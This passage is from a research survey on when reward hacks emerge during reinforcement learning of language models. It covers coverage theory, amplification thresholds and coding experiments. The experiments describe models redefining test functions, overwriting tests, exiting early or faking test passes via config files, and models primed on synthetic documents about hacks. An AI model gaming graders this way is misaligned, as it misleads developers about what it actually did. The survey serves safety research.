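The authors reproduced the barrier in a synthetic task with 128 tokens per response and 32 options for each token. After pretraining, 4 of 32 prompt types had a likelihood below 10⁻¹². Running policy gradient for 4,000 steps, with 1,024 samples per step, did not improve performance on any of the four. Their check on real models is weaker. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B did better than its base model on most of 500 math problems, but both had an estimated likelihood of zero on the hardest ones. These estimates used 64 attempts per problem, and a model that succeeds 4% of the time would fail all 64 about one time in 14.

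How soon a model finds a reward hack depends on the prompts where the hack is most likely, whereas learning to answer every question correctly depends on the prompts where the model is least likely to succeed. Suppose a hack has a probability of 1% on one prompt in a thousand and is impossible on the others. If every prompt gets 16 rollouts per pass through the data, the model first finds the hack after about six passes on average. The barrier on the other 999 prompts doesn't delay this discovery, although it may keep the hack from earning reward on those prompts.

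### Outcome rewards and process rewards

An outcome reward scores only the finished response. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu also studied a *process reward*, which checks after every token whether the text so far agrees with the correct response. Their algorithm draws candidates for the first token until one passes, keeps it, and moves on to the second. Each of the N tokens takes at most about k tries, so the worst-case number of queries falls from order kᴺ to order Nk, ignoring logarithms and the factors of γ and ε. The number of queries then depends on a token-level likelihood quantile, which is determined by the lowest probability the model gives any single correct token rather than by the product of all the token probabilities.

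The lock shows the size of the difference:

| Chance of the right action at each step | Average episodes with an outcome reward | Average checks with a process reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.1 trillion | 80 |
| 0.5 | 1 million | 40 |
| 0.9 | 8 | 22 |

In the last row, the process reward takes more checks, but each check covers only one of the 20 actions in an episode. The process reward's advantage shrinks from very large to small as the prior improves. In the synthetic experiment, a process reward also raised the average likelihood of the four prompt types where the outcome reward had failed.

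Whether this makes hacks easier to find depends on which steps earn process reward. If the process reward accurately rewards only the steps of an honest solution, it makes that solution easier to reach without leading the agent toward an exploit. But process rewards are also proxies, and they can reward steps toward an exploit. For example, a grader that gives partial credit for each passing test would also reward an agent for disabling the tests one by one, so the agent could learn the exploit in stages. This is an extrapolation from the theorem, which assumes a process reward without errors.

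### How pretraining creates coverage

All these bounds take the pretrained model's probabilities as given. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, ask why pretraining would make good responses likely enough to find. They use a more forgiving measure than the coverage coefficient, which a single badly covered response can make enormous. Their *coverage profile* is

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N(\pi\,\|\,\hat\pi)=\Pr_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\hat\pi(y\mid x)}\ge N\right],$$

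the share of responses from a target distribution π that the model π̂ makes at least N times too rare. (N is now a number of samples.) If this share is small, drawing about N responses and keeping the best one does almost as well as the target distribution, and if it is large, that method fails.

Pretraining maximizes the log-probability of the training text. A model that gives some kind of text 1/N of its true probability loses log N each time such text occurs, so it can't greatly underestimate the probability of a behavior that appears repeatedly in the data. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a model that learns the frequency of a single rare event. Suppose one program in 10,000 overwrites its own tests. A training set of 100,000 programs will contain about ten examples, and the estimated frequency has a 97% chance of being at least half the true one. A training set of 1,000 programs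 will usually contain no examples, in which case the estimate is zero.

The main theorem extends this to sequences. Coverage improves with more data at a rate that doesn't depend explicitly on response length, and it improves somewhat faster for larger N. Cross-entropy loss, the usual measure of pretraining quality, can grow with length, so it can make a model look worse at producing rare responses than it is. In an experiment on a graph puzzle, the model's divergence from the training distribution kept falling while coverage sometimes got worse. A developer therefore can't tell from a falling pretraining loss whether hacks are becoming easier or harder to sample.

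The theorem requires that the training data contain the behavior with reasonable frequency. Public code and discussions of it plausibly meet that condition for familiar exploits, such as skipping a failing test or hard-coding an expected answer. The data can't contain a bug in a company's private grader, but it can contain the general idea of looking for one. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes experiments in which altering the pretraining mixture changed which behaviors RL later amplified. Removing examples of cheating from the data might therefore lower a hack's base rate, but the model could still assemble the exploit from ordinary programming skills.

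### Does RL go beyond the base model?

If RL only made existing behaviors more frequent, a developer could find every hack that training might produce by sampling the base model many times. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence that RL works this way. The study compared models before and after RL on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, using *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts.

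The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percentage points more problems than its trained version at k = 128. In another experiment, RL raised pass@1 on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell. The base models could solve nearly all the problems that their trained versions could. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the base models' results. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the base model's correct answers to 25 very hard questions and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them.

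*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a similar result on a small scale. After RL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 29 grade-school math problems that its most probable answer had previously got wrong. The base model also solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each.

RL can even find fewer solutions than repeated sampling from the base model. In *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, Song, Kempe and Munos (2025) compared how many training questions a model solved at any point during RL with how many the base model solved in the same number of samples. RL was ahead at first but eventually fell behind. As the model concentrated on answers that had worked, it also gave less varied answers to questions it had never solved. If hacks behave like correct answers, a hack that hasn't appeared early in a run may become less likely than it was at the start.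 A bonus for rarely seen answers helped the models solve more training questions, and it might also help them find more exploits.

Small changes to individual tokens can produce a large change in the whole response. *Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, 2026) compared the next-token probabilities of a 32-billion-parameter model before and after RL. The probabilities hardly changed at more than 83% of positions under one training method and more than 98% under another. Where they did change, RL mostly moved probability among tokens that were already candidates. Inserting a small fraction of the trained model's tokens into the base model's responses recovered the gains from RL. A hack could depend on similarly few choices, such as whether to open a test file.

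In later experiments, reinforcement learning found solutions that large samples from the base model had missed. Deng, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Reasoning Capabilities in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning Exploration*, tested models on competition problems where the base model's pass@1024 was zero. Ordinary GRPO with a KL penalty reached a pass@1024 of between 12.5% and 25% on these problems, depending on the model and the year of the competition. A variant with a different penalty, designed to allow more exploration, reached up to 48%. The researchers argue that the usual penalty keeps a model within the base model's support, because the best policy under that penalty gives no probability to a response that has none under the base model. But a language model normally gives every token some probability, and the gains from ordinary GRPO suggest that the penalty doesn't strictly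 confine the model in practice.

Part of the gain could also come from how one selects such problems. A base model that solves a problem once in 2,000 attempts on average has a 60% chance of failing 1,024 times in a row, and a 40% chance of solving it at least once in the next 1,024. If a study uses the same attempts to select a problem and to give the base model a score of zero, even an unchanged model would appear to improve when retested.

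*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) used a controlled task in which the hardest problems required shortcuts. The base model solved none of the 32 problems in the two hardest groups, with 1,024 attempts at each problem. RL's advantage over a simpler training method was largest on the harder problems, and it was still improving when training ended. According to the paper, such shortcuts can be valid procedures or invalid steps that exploit a reward for the final answer alone, so a new "solution" in such an experiment may be a reward hack.

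The length and design of the training also matter. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026), ordinary RL lowered average pass@256 by 0.5 percentage points. The average rose by 9.8 points when each of three training rounds began with a few worked solutions from a teacher for problems at the edge of the model's ability. This supports the barrier for outcome rewards and shows that a little outside information can be enough to get past it. *From Base Rollouts to RL Reasoning* (2026) cites evidence that prolonged RL solves tasks that the base model fails even with many samples. It therefore treats the claim that RL only reweights existing responses as applying only to the training recipes and durations that researchers have tested.

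The two sides disagree less than it seems, because zero successes in 1,024 attempts is weak evidence of impossibility. That result is compatible with a success rate of up to about 0.3%, and a training run with a million rollouts would find a response a thousand times rarer. The base model's probabilities also stop applying after the first update. Suppose a hack requires three unusual decisions, each with probability 1%, so that its base rate is one in a million. If the first two, such as listing the test directory and reading the grading script, also help with honest work, training on other prompts might raise each of them to 50%. The hack's probability would then be one in 400, even though no rollout had contained it yet. A developer who sampled the base model 10,000 times before training would have had a 99% chance of never seeing the hack.

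## How often a rare behavior must succeed before training adopts it

When a rare hack first appears in a rollout and earns its reward, the model usually changes very little. Suppose a hack has a base rate of one in 100,000 and a run consists of 10,000 groups of 8 rollouts. A group of G rollouts contains at least one hack with probability

$$1-(1-p)^G ,$$

which is about 0.008% here, so the whole run should produce about 0.8 such groups. The chance of a first hit is about 55%. But even if the next update made the hack ten times as likely, the second hit would still be 10,000 rollouts away on average. In the meantime, 1,250 groups would push the model toward whatever else earns reward.

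A group of rollouts changes the policy only if it contains both successes and failures, so a successful hack doesn't change the policy if the other seven rollouts earn the same reward without hacking. *Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that when success is rare, the learning signal comes unevenly, from a few of these mixed groups. Two runs with identical settings can therefore get very different amounts of it.

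Groups without the hack can also make it less likely. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, calculate how often this can happen. Let μ be the probability that a rollout succeeds in any way, and τ the probability that it succeeds in one particular rare way. A group then changes the policy without containing the rare behavior with probability

$$(1-\tau)^G-(\mu-\tau)^G-(1-\mu)^G .$$

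The first term is the chance that the rare behavior is absent. The other two remove the groups in which all rollouts succeed or all fail. For μ = 30% and τ = 1%, the result is 41% for groups of 2, 87% for groups of 8, 72% for groups of 32 and 8% for groups of 256. It is lower for very small groups because they often produce no update, and for very large groups because they usually include the rare behavior.

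Plyusov and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics. Its average pass@256, which depends on rare correct solutions, was 70.5% before training, 75.0% after training with groups of 2, 64.1% with groups of 8 and 70.1% with groups of 32. The rare solutions here were legitimate, but a rare hack that earns the same reward as a common honest solution should lose probability in the same way.

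### A key that stops working

How many successes does it take, then? Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues built their puzzle world to answer this for models whose habits they knew exactly. In a typical game, the agent has to open a locked chest, with a key and a hammer lying next to it. The key normally works 80% of the time. In a small share ν of games the lock has changed, so the key never works and the hammer does. Every failure looks the same, so after k failures an ideal agent believes that the lock has changed with probability

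$$\pi(k)=\frac{\nu}{\nu+(1-\nu)\,0.2^k}.$$

For ν = 5%, this probability is 21% after one failure and 57% after two. Switching to the hammer is the better choice when the probability is above 44%, so the ideal agent tries the key twice and switches if both attempts fail.

The researchers trained small language models from scratch on 9 million games by a scripted player that followed this formula. They could make early switching rarer by mixing in games by another player that kept trying the key until it had failed four times. Depending on the mix, the rate of switching after two failures ranged from 1 in 23 decisions to 1 in 23,000. A standard RL run consisted of 102,400 attempts, with a reward of 1 for leaving the room in time.

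When the switch was common in the training games, RL improved the models' decisions about when to make it. For a reliable rule, the probability of switching fell from 22% to 10% after one failure, when switching was too early, and rose from 56% to 77% after two. When the switch appeared in 1 in 232 decisions or fewer, none of 90 runs learned it, and RL cut its already low probability by between a quarter and a half.

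Near the boundary, the model usually learned to switch tools for either all nine test rules or none. Of 210 runs, 138 ended with it switching for none, 53 for all nine, and 19 for some. In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool on one of the rules during RL, yet its probability of switching on that rule rose by 93 percentage points. The model had apparently learned a general skill of trying the other tool after repeated failures, and successes on any rule contributed to it.

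### About 35 successful groups

Whether a particular run took off looked like chance, but the odds depended on one number that Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues could compute before training. Let qᵢ be the probability that the base model, in one attempt at problem i, switches after two or three failures and wins. If a run presents each problem r times to groups of G attempts, the expected number of successful groups is

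$$D=\sum_i r\,\bigl(1-(1-q_i)^G\bigr).$$

About 35 expected successful groups gave a run even odds of taking off. With about 10, one run in ten took off, and with about 80, nine in ten did. The curve that the researchers fitted to 400 runs simplifies to roughly

$$P(\text{take-off})\approx 1-\exp\bigl(-0.0032\,D^{1.5}\bigr).$$

The exponent of 1.5 suggests that successes build on one another, since it would be 1 if every successful group had the same independent chance of setting off the change. Results from splitting a fixed budget into restarts from the base model fit this interpretation. The number of seeds out of 10 that took off at least once fell from 9 with 1 restart to 7 with 2, 5 with 4 and 3 with 8. Each restart discards the progress made so far, which would do no harm if the chances were independent. Continuing a run that had not taken off led it to take off in 21 of 30 cases.

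Two simpler counts predicted take-off less well. One was the total number of winning attempts, Σ rGqᵢ, which can't explain why runs with larger groups took off less often given the same number of attempts. At the most favorable level of rarity, 9 of 10 runs took off at group sizes of 4 and 16 each, 3 of 10 at 64, and 1 of 10 at 256.

The researchers explain this by saying that a second winner in a group adds little. The update formula doesn't quite imply this, because in their version of GRPO a second winner in a group of 16 nearly doubles the total weight on winning attempts, from 0.059 to 0.109. The number of suitable problems probably matters too. The lock has changed in only 5% of problems, and in about half of those the step limit leaves time to switch after two failures. The switch can therefore earn a reward in only about ten of the 400 problems that the budget covers with groups of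 256, compared with about 640 of the 25,600 it covers with groups of 4.

The other count was the number of distinct problems with at least one winning attempt. When the researchers showed 400 problems once each, 1 of 10 runs took off, but when they showed the same 400 problems eight times each, all 10 did. Repetition helped even more than D predicts. With the number of groups held fixed, 6 of 10 runs took off when each problem appeared once, and all 10 did when each appeared 32 times. D uses the base model's probabilities, but the probabilities rise during training. After 100 steps, the chance of a winning switch had grown about sixfold on problems the model had seen eight times.

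The count also explains the 90 failures. When the switch occurred in 1 in 232 decisions, the researchers raised the budget to four and eight times the original, and 15 of 20 runs adopted it, compared with a predicted 15.1. By the formula, a switch ten times rarer would need about 40 times the original budget for an even chance of adoption.

To test whether the result depended on one training recipe, Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues repeated seven of the tests under twelve changes, for a total of 910 runs including the original recipe. The number of successful groups was the best of the three predictors in every setting, but the number needed varied:

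| Change of recipe | Successful groups needed, relative to the original |
|---|---|
| Lower learning rate, or a simpler optimizer (SGD) | 2 to 3 times as many |
| Strong penalty for drifting from the base model | About 1.5 times |
| Advantage divided by the group's standard deviation | About 1.5 times |
| No gradient clipping, or a model of 1.3 or 85 million parameters | No detectable difference |

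The researchers say the threshold of 35 is specific to their world and recipe, and their fit did not predict recipes outside the range they had tested. They studied one family of algorithms, models of at most 85 million parameters and a language of 108 words. They also tried OLMo-3-7B, a real pretrained model, but could not run RL on it because it won only 60% of ordinary games. Most of its failures came from invalid replies.

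Switching tools was also a legitimate skill, so applying the count to hacks is an inference. The threshold for hacks could differ for two reasons. Switching tools worked on every rule, whereas an exploit that depends on a bug in one grader may succeed on only a few prompts. And when the lock had changed, no familiar action could succeed, whereas a hack often competes with honest solutions.

If the threshold of 35 successes also applied to reward hacks, a hack with a base rate of one in a million would need about 35 million rollouts for a 50% chance of adoption, compared with an average of one million for its first success. The coverage bounds describe how many rollouts that first success takes.

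### A hidden word in a story

Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) describes an experiment with an artificial hack on a pretrained model, Llama 3.2-1B-Instruct. Prime Intellect, which provides tools for RL training, asked the model to write a story about an ancient forest and rewarded one particular word without telling the model. Each run lasted 100 steps, with 128 rollouts per step.

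The table below compares the reported results with the average wait for the first hit, which is 1/(1 − (1 − p)¹²⁸) steps if p stays at its initial value.

| Rewarded word | Base rate | Average step of first hit (calculated) | Steps until half of the stories contain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | 5.5 | Over 100 (47.7% at step 100) |
| Copper | 0.31% | 3.0 | 45 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 2.2 | 44 |
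| Midnight | 1.56% | 1.2 | 18 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 1.0 | 11 |
| Whisper | 83.59% | 1.0 | 0 |

The first success comes within a few steps even for "Tuesday", so most of the delay is amplification. Prime Intellect instead attributes the delay at low base rates to an early "search" phase that takes up most of the total time. This phase could be a period in which the model already gets successes, but too few to change it reliably, which would match the puzzle world. If the base rates are right, it can't be a wait for the first success.

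The base rates are uncertain. All six are multiples of 1/640, which suggests that Prime Intellect estimated them from 640 stories. "Tuesday" would then have appeared in one of them, "copper" in two and "ocean" in three. One appearance in 640 is compatible with a true rate between about 1 in 25,000 and 1 in 115. If the true rate were 1 in 5,000, the first hit would take about 40 steps on average, and waiting for it would account for a large part of the delay. The conclusion is safer for "copper" and "ocean", though not certain.

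The odds of the rarer words also seem to have grown more slowly once training began. For "midnight" and "forgotten" to go from their base rates to 50% in the reported time, their odds must have risen by about 25% per step on average, compared with about 13% for "copper" and "ocean" and 7% for "Tuesday". At 25% per step, "copper" would have reached 50% in only 26 steps and "Tuesday" in 29.

A toy model by the research group Geodesic offers a reason. In a simple policy that chooses among a few actions, the average update to an action is proportional to its advantage times its probability. A rare action therefore starts from a low level and also receives weak updates. While its probability p is small and its advantage roughly constant,

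$$\frac{dp}{dt}\approx c\,p^2 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad t\approx\frac1c\left(\frac1{p_0}-\frac1p\right),$$

where p₀ is the base rate and c depends on the learning rate and the advantage. The time to adoption is then almost inversely proportional to the base rate, whereas with a constant growth rate it would depend only on the logarithm. "Copper" is a fifth as common as "midnight". It should take about 25 steps by the logarithmic rule and about 92 by the other, and it took 45.

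Some words may also be harder to add. "Copper" fits naturally into a forest story, for instance as a copper key, and rewarding it hardly changed the other words Prime Intellect tracked. Rewarding "Tuesday" shifted nine of the tracked words by more than 5 percentage points, because the model began writing a different kind of story.

### When the intended task stops teaching

In other experiments, Prime Intellect gave the model writing rules, such as using no commas or writing exactly five sentences. The total reward was a weighted sum of a visible score for following the rules and a hidden score for using the word "silver". Prime Intellect changed how it computed the visible score but kept the prompts and the hidden score the same.

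| Visible task | Visible score during training | Steps until half of responses contain "silver" |
|---|---|---|
| Pass every check at once | Stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Pass only the easiest check | 1.0 from the start | 47 |
| Pass any one check | 1.0 from the start | 51 |
| Average over all checks | Rises from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average over seven checks | Rises from 0.72 to 0.9 | 77 |

The model adopted the hack fastest when the intended task was impossible and slowest when it could still improve at that task. Prime Intellect interprets this as competition between the task and the hack for a limited learning signal. When a further rule banned the letter "v", the model adopted "silver" more readily, even though the word broke that rule. The ban also excluded many ordinary words, so the visible score stopped improving sooner.

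The competition is easiest to see in versions of GRPO that divide advantages by the group's standard deviation. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) calculates that a lone success in a group of 16 has an advantage of √15, or about 3.87, while a success in an evenly split group has an advantage of 1. Suppose the hidden word adds 0.2 to the reward and one rollout in 16 contains it. If all visible scores are equal, that rollout's advantage is 3.87, and it would be the same if the word added only 0.01. If the visible scores vary with a standard deviation of 0.16, the word contributes only about 1.1. Without the division, variation in the visible scores doesn't shrink the average push toward the word, but it makes the update noisier, so the push is a smaller part of it.

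Prime Intellect appears to report one run per setting, so differences of about ten steps may be due to chance. The same caution applies to its finding that an instruction not to write about metals made the 1B model adopt "silver" sooner, at step 41 instead of 64. A 3B model showed a smaller difference in the same direction.

A response can also contain a hidden word and still be well written, whereas overwriting the tests replaces an honest solution. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda repeatedly trained a 4-billion-parameter model on programming problems where overwriting the tests earned the same reward as an honest solution. On a hard set, where the model initially solved 20% of problems, all the runs without a monitor ended up hacking. On an easier set, where it initially solved 49%, only 60% of those runs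 did, and they started about 70 steps later on average. Extending the runs on the easier set from 400 to 800 steps made little difference, so the easier problems seem to have prevented some hacking rather than only delaying it.

Honest solutions in the same group also reduce a hack's advantage. In a group of 16, a single successful hack's advantage falls from 3.87 to 0.88 if eight honest solutions also succeed, and together those eight push the model toward honest work much harder than the hack pushes it toward hacking. Geodesic proves that in its toy model, when two actions share the highest reward, the one that starts out more likely becomes increasingly likely relative to the other. This result holds for average updates, but with small groups, a few lucky early samples can decide which action the model ends up favoring.

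The outcome is different if the hack earns a higher reward. In another example from Geodesic, a faithful attempt earns 0.8 on average, because the model can't solve every problem, and a hack always earns 1. If the hack starts out rare, the model first learns to solve problems faithfully. Once nearly every attempt is faithful, the average reward is close to 0.8, so a faithful attempt has almost no advantage, while a hack still has an advantage of about 0.2. With enough further training, hacking becomes the dominant behavior.

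*Countdown-Code* (2026), a testbed for reward hacking in coding tasks, reports timing consistent with this account. In two of its models, cheating began when the true reward leveled off. In two others, it began as the true reward fell, which is weaker evidence because the cheating may have caused the fall.

### No fixed floor

The puzzle world and the keyword experiment both suggest that rarity delays adoption and makes it less likely within a given budget, but that no base rate makes it impossible. Prime Intellect concludes that there is "no rarity floor", but its rarest word appeared in roughly one story in 640, far more often than a one-in-a-million exploit would. The puzzle world provides better evidence, because a switch that 30 runs had failed to learn became learnable with a larger budget. The fitted curve also never reaches zero. If it still holds at one expected successful group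 per run, about 0.3% of such runs would take off.

A more varied training set could have a similar effect to a larger budget. *Physics of RL* models a rare pattern of reasoning that competes with skills specific to each environment. If the pattern transfers between environments and the skills don't, training needs more environments to adopt a pattern that starts out rarer. But training can still fail to adopt the pattern if the model learns the environment-specific skills first and has little left to gain.

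Base rates alone therefore don't predict when training will adopt a behavior, and Deng and colleagues found that a higher initial hacking rate doesn't always lead to earlier onset. A short pilot run can be especially misleading. Based on the curve from the puzzle world, a pilot with 10 expected successful groups has a 90% chance of not adopting the behavior. A full run with eight times the budget would have 80 expected successful groups and a 90% chance of adopting it.

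## When reward hacks appear in coding environments

Several research groups have trained language models on programming tasks with a flawed grader and recorded when the models began to exploit it. In one experiment, hacking became dominant after about 25 training steps, while in others it hardly appeared.

### Redefining the test function

In *Steering RL Training* (2025), Wong, Engels and Nanda trained Qwen3-4B on medium and hard problems from the programming site LeetCode. In each prompt, they told the model that a function called run_tests() would evaluate its solution, but not that the grader would run the model's own version of run_tests() if it defined one. The model could therefore pass by defining a run_tests() that did nothing.

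Before training, the model hacked the tests or tried to in 0.09% of its responses. Each training step used 256 rollouts in 16 groups of 16, one group per problem, so at that rate the first attempt should come after about five steps. Hacks began to outnumber correct solutions after roughly 80 to 100 steps. This happened in every run without an intervention, with three random seeds for each setup. At the initial rate, about 18 to 23 groups would have contained an attempt by then, somewhat fewer than the 35 successful groups that gave a run even odds of take-off in the puzzle world.

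After 200 steps, the models hacked about 79% of the evaluation problems. In another 14% of cases, they wrote a correct solution but still added their own test function. Each evaluation prompt used one of ten names for the function, so the models had learned more than just to write "run_tests".

The responses that combined a correct solution with a test function the model wrote itself may have made the hack easier to find. These responses earn the full reward, so training can strengthen the habit of writing a test function before it has rewarded any hack. One intervention supports this. When the researchers removed every successful hack from the updates, attempts to redefine the function still became more common, and the final models hacked 0.9% of the time instead of almost never.

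Wong, Engels and Nanda also tried two other prompts and two other loopholes, with one run each. Hacking appeared within 200 steps in all four runs. The final hacking rate was lowest, at about 21%, when the prompt explained that the test function raises an error if a test fails.

### Failure, retreat and return

Wu and Tang used the same number of rollouts per step and the same learning rate, so the step counts are roughly comparable. Their two models, Microsoft's Phi-4-mini and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, tried to rewrite the tests in a large share of the early rollouts but mostly failed. After about ten steps they mostly stopped and tried to solve the problems instead, but rarely succeeded. After about step 25 they went back to rewriting the tests, this time with print statements in place of real checks. All five seeds of both models followed this pattern.

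Twenty-five steps amount to 6,400 rollouts, compared with 20,000 to 26,000 for Qwen3-4B in the other experiment. The high rate of early attempts probably explains much of the difference, because a model that often rewrites the tests only has to find, by chance, a version that passes.

By the end of training, Phi-4-mini hacked 99.9% of test problems and Llama-3.2-3B hacked 78.9%. Hacking also displaced what the models would otherwise have learned. When Wu and Tang removed access to the tests, Phi-4-mini solved 1.2% of the LeetCode problems, while a copy trained without the loophole solved 15.2%.

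Two further experiments show that a model's return to hacking depends on how often it is rewarded for honest solutions. In the first, Wu and Tang replaced the medium and hard problems with easy and medium ones. Phi-4-mini kept solving them honestly and never returned to hacking, but Llama-3.2-3B, which solved fewer, did. In the second, they capped the number of correct solutions that could contribute to each update at 50, 40, 30, 20 or 10. The lower the cap, the sooner both models returned to hacking.

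Wu and Tang suggest that the models learned more about what a passing output looks like during the period of honest work, which made their second attempt at hacking more effective. A simpler explanation is that a few early rollouts happened to use print statements and training took some time to amplify them. The experiments with easier problems and capped rewards are compatible with both explanations.

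### A small share of cheating examples

*Countdown-Code* gives the model an arithmetic puzzle in which it has to combine numbers such as 6, 83, 96 and 10 to reach a target such as 57. The model receives the puzzle in one file and the test in another, and has to return both files with its edits. It can get the reward by solving the puzzle, but also by changing the target to a number it can reach or by making the test always return True.

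Out of eight models trained with RL alone, only Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to hack. The other six got better at the puzzle instead.

Before RL, developers often use *supervised fine-tuning*, which trains a model to imitate example responses. The researchers had OpenAI's o4-mini write the examples and, following common practice, kept those that passed the test. When o4-mini couldn't find a solution, it occasionally cheated without being told to. About 1.2% of the 15,599 examples they kept, or nearly 190, were hacks.

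The researchers used these examples to fine-tune the six models that hadn't hacked, then repeated the RL. Their hacking rates again started near zero, but hacking now appeared within 100 steps. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B peaked at 80% to 90% during training. Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%, and Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero.

The low starting rate can hide how much fine-tuning has changed the search. If a model reproduces the hacks at their frequency in the data, even the first step, with 32 puzzles and 8 rollouts per puzzle, contains about three hacks. The model then finds its first hack almost immediately, and most of the 100 steps amplify the behavior.

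The researchers also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct without the cheating examples, keeping everything else the same. Hacking then stayed near zero for the entire RL run, so the cheating examples caused the hacking, not fine-tuning in general. The examples also influenced which hack the model used. When trained with them, the model overwrote the test in nearly all of its hacks, as in the examples from o4-mini. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had found its hack through RL alone, always changed the target instead.

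In another experiment, the researchers fixed the number of examples at 2,000 and made 5%, 10% or 20% of them hacks. Hacking began latest in the 5% runs. Llama-3.2-3B reached a hacking rate of about 80% at all three percentages, although it had stayed below 20% after the earlier fine-tuning. It was also trained on far fewer honest examples this time, so the higher share of hacks may not be the only reason. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct leveled off at about 19% in the 5% run, well below the 60% it reached without any fine-tuning. Training on nineteen honest examples for every hack may have made this model more likely to produce honest solutions than it was before.

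### Telling the model about the hack

In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately gave a model knowledge of hacks to study whether models that learn to hack also misbehave elsewhere. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) describes their method. The RL took place in coding environments from Anthropic's production training. In one setting, the system prompt described the hacks. In the other, the prompt didn't mention them, but the model first trained on *synthetic documents*, such as made-up news articles, blog posts and research papers that discuss the hacks. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* (Yudelson and Ivanov, 2026) says, second-hand and without figures, that Anthropic had a very hard time getting its model Claude to find hacks at all without either kind of help.

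Golechha, Black and Bloom work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. They repeated the experiment with four open models, two sizes of Olmo 3 from the Allen Institute for AI and two of GPT-OSS from OpenAI. A program could fake a pass in three ways. It could exit with a success code before the tests ran, return an object that compares as equal to everything, or add a configuration file that reports failed tests as passed.

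When the prompt described these hacks and asked the models not to use them, all four models learned to hack under most settings, although Golechha and colleagues could not get the larger GPT-OSS model to do so consistently. They also tried six prompt endings on the smaller Olmo model. It learned to hack with all of them, soonest when the prompt asked for hacks and latest when it forbade them.

Results were more divided in the setting with documents, where Golechha and colleagues trained each model on about 70,000 documents. When asked general questions about reward hacking, the trained models mentioned the three specific hacks 25% to 30% of the time, compared with 0% to 7% before training. Without hints, they used the hacks very rarely, while the original models never did. RL turned this small tendency into regular hacking in both Olmo models, with two seeds each. Neither GPT-OSS model learned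 to hack in either of its two runs. In another set of runs, the researchers mistakenly combined the documents with the prompt, and all four models learned to hack.

Golechha and colleagues got consistent hacking only after moving to much harder problems, on which Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored about 5%. For the runs with documents, they also had to enlarge the groups and loosen a limit on how far each update can raise a rare token's probability.

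*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) tested the same three hacks with four other models (Qwen2.5-Coder in two sizes, Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B), training for 500 steps on 1,461 hard problems. All four learned to hack, whether the hacks were described in the prompt or only in synthetic documents they had trained on. Prompts that prohibited hacking delayed and reduced it but didn't prevent it. After training on documents, Gemma and Llama mostly exited early, and the larger Qwen model mostly used the configuration file. The smaller Qwen model adopted the early exit later and used it less often. The documents covered all three hacks, so knowing about the hacks doesn't by itself determine which one training will amplify, or when.

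### Models that can hack but rarely do

The clearest negative result comes from EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*. The nonprofit research group built about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit, each with its own flawed grader. The easiest exploit only required the model to insert a particular string in a comment. One of the harder ones required code that altered the test inputs before the grader calculated the expected answers. Every problem description contained a hint, disguised as a specification, a log or an error message, so in principle the model could work out the exploit.

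The researchers trained mainly Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. They tried single attempts at each problem and several attempts with feedback, and they varied the mix of exploits and the training settings. Hacking grew very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told the models to look for exploits. In an example run, the measure of hacking rose about five times more slowly than the reward. Even that measure overstated hacking, because many of the apparent hacks were genuine attempts with bugs that a weak set of tests had missed.

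EleutherAI then used fine-tuning to find out whether the models couldn't find the exploits or just didn't use them. The researchers trained several models on 371 examples covering 13 exploit types and tested them on the other 13:

| Model after fine-tuning | Exploits used when asked to hack | Exploits used when not asked |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | About 35% | Below 5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | About 35% | About 25% |

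The two models were about equally able to find new exploits but differed greatly in how often they used them. It helps to split the base rate into two factors:

$$p = P(\text{the model looks for an exploit})\times P(\text{it finds one, given that it looks}).$$

If a model always looks for an exploit when asked to hack, the second factor is about 0.35 for both models. The first factor, the chance that a model looks, is then about 0.7 for GPT-OSS and below 0.15 for Qwen when they aren't asked to hack. This calculation is rough, because a model may come across an exploit without looking for one. But it shows how a model that can hack when asked may rarely do so otherwise, and why a developer who estimates the risk from what a model can do when asked may expect hacking earlier than it occurs.

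EleutherAI suspects that this slow-changing tendency is also why the Qwen models learned so slowly in RL. This is plausible but hard to confirm because the fine-tuning experiment used a different size of Qwen model. Both studies with LeetCode problems also found that a Qwen3 model can readily learn to hack. In Wu and Tang's study, Qwen3-4B ended up hacking 79% of the problems, about the same share as in Wong, Engels and Nanda's study.

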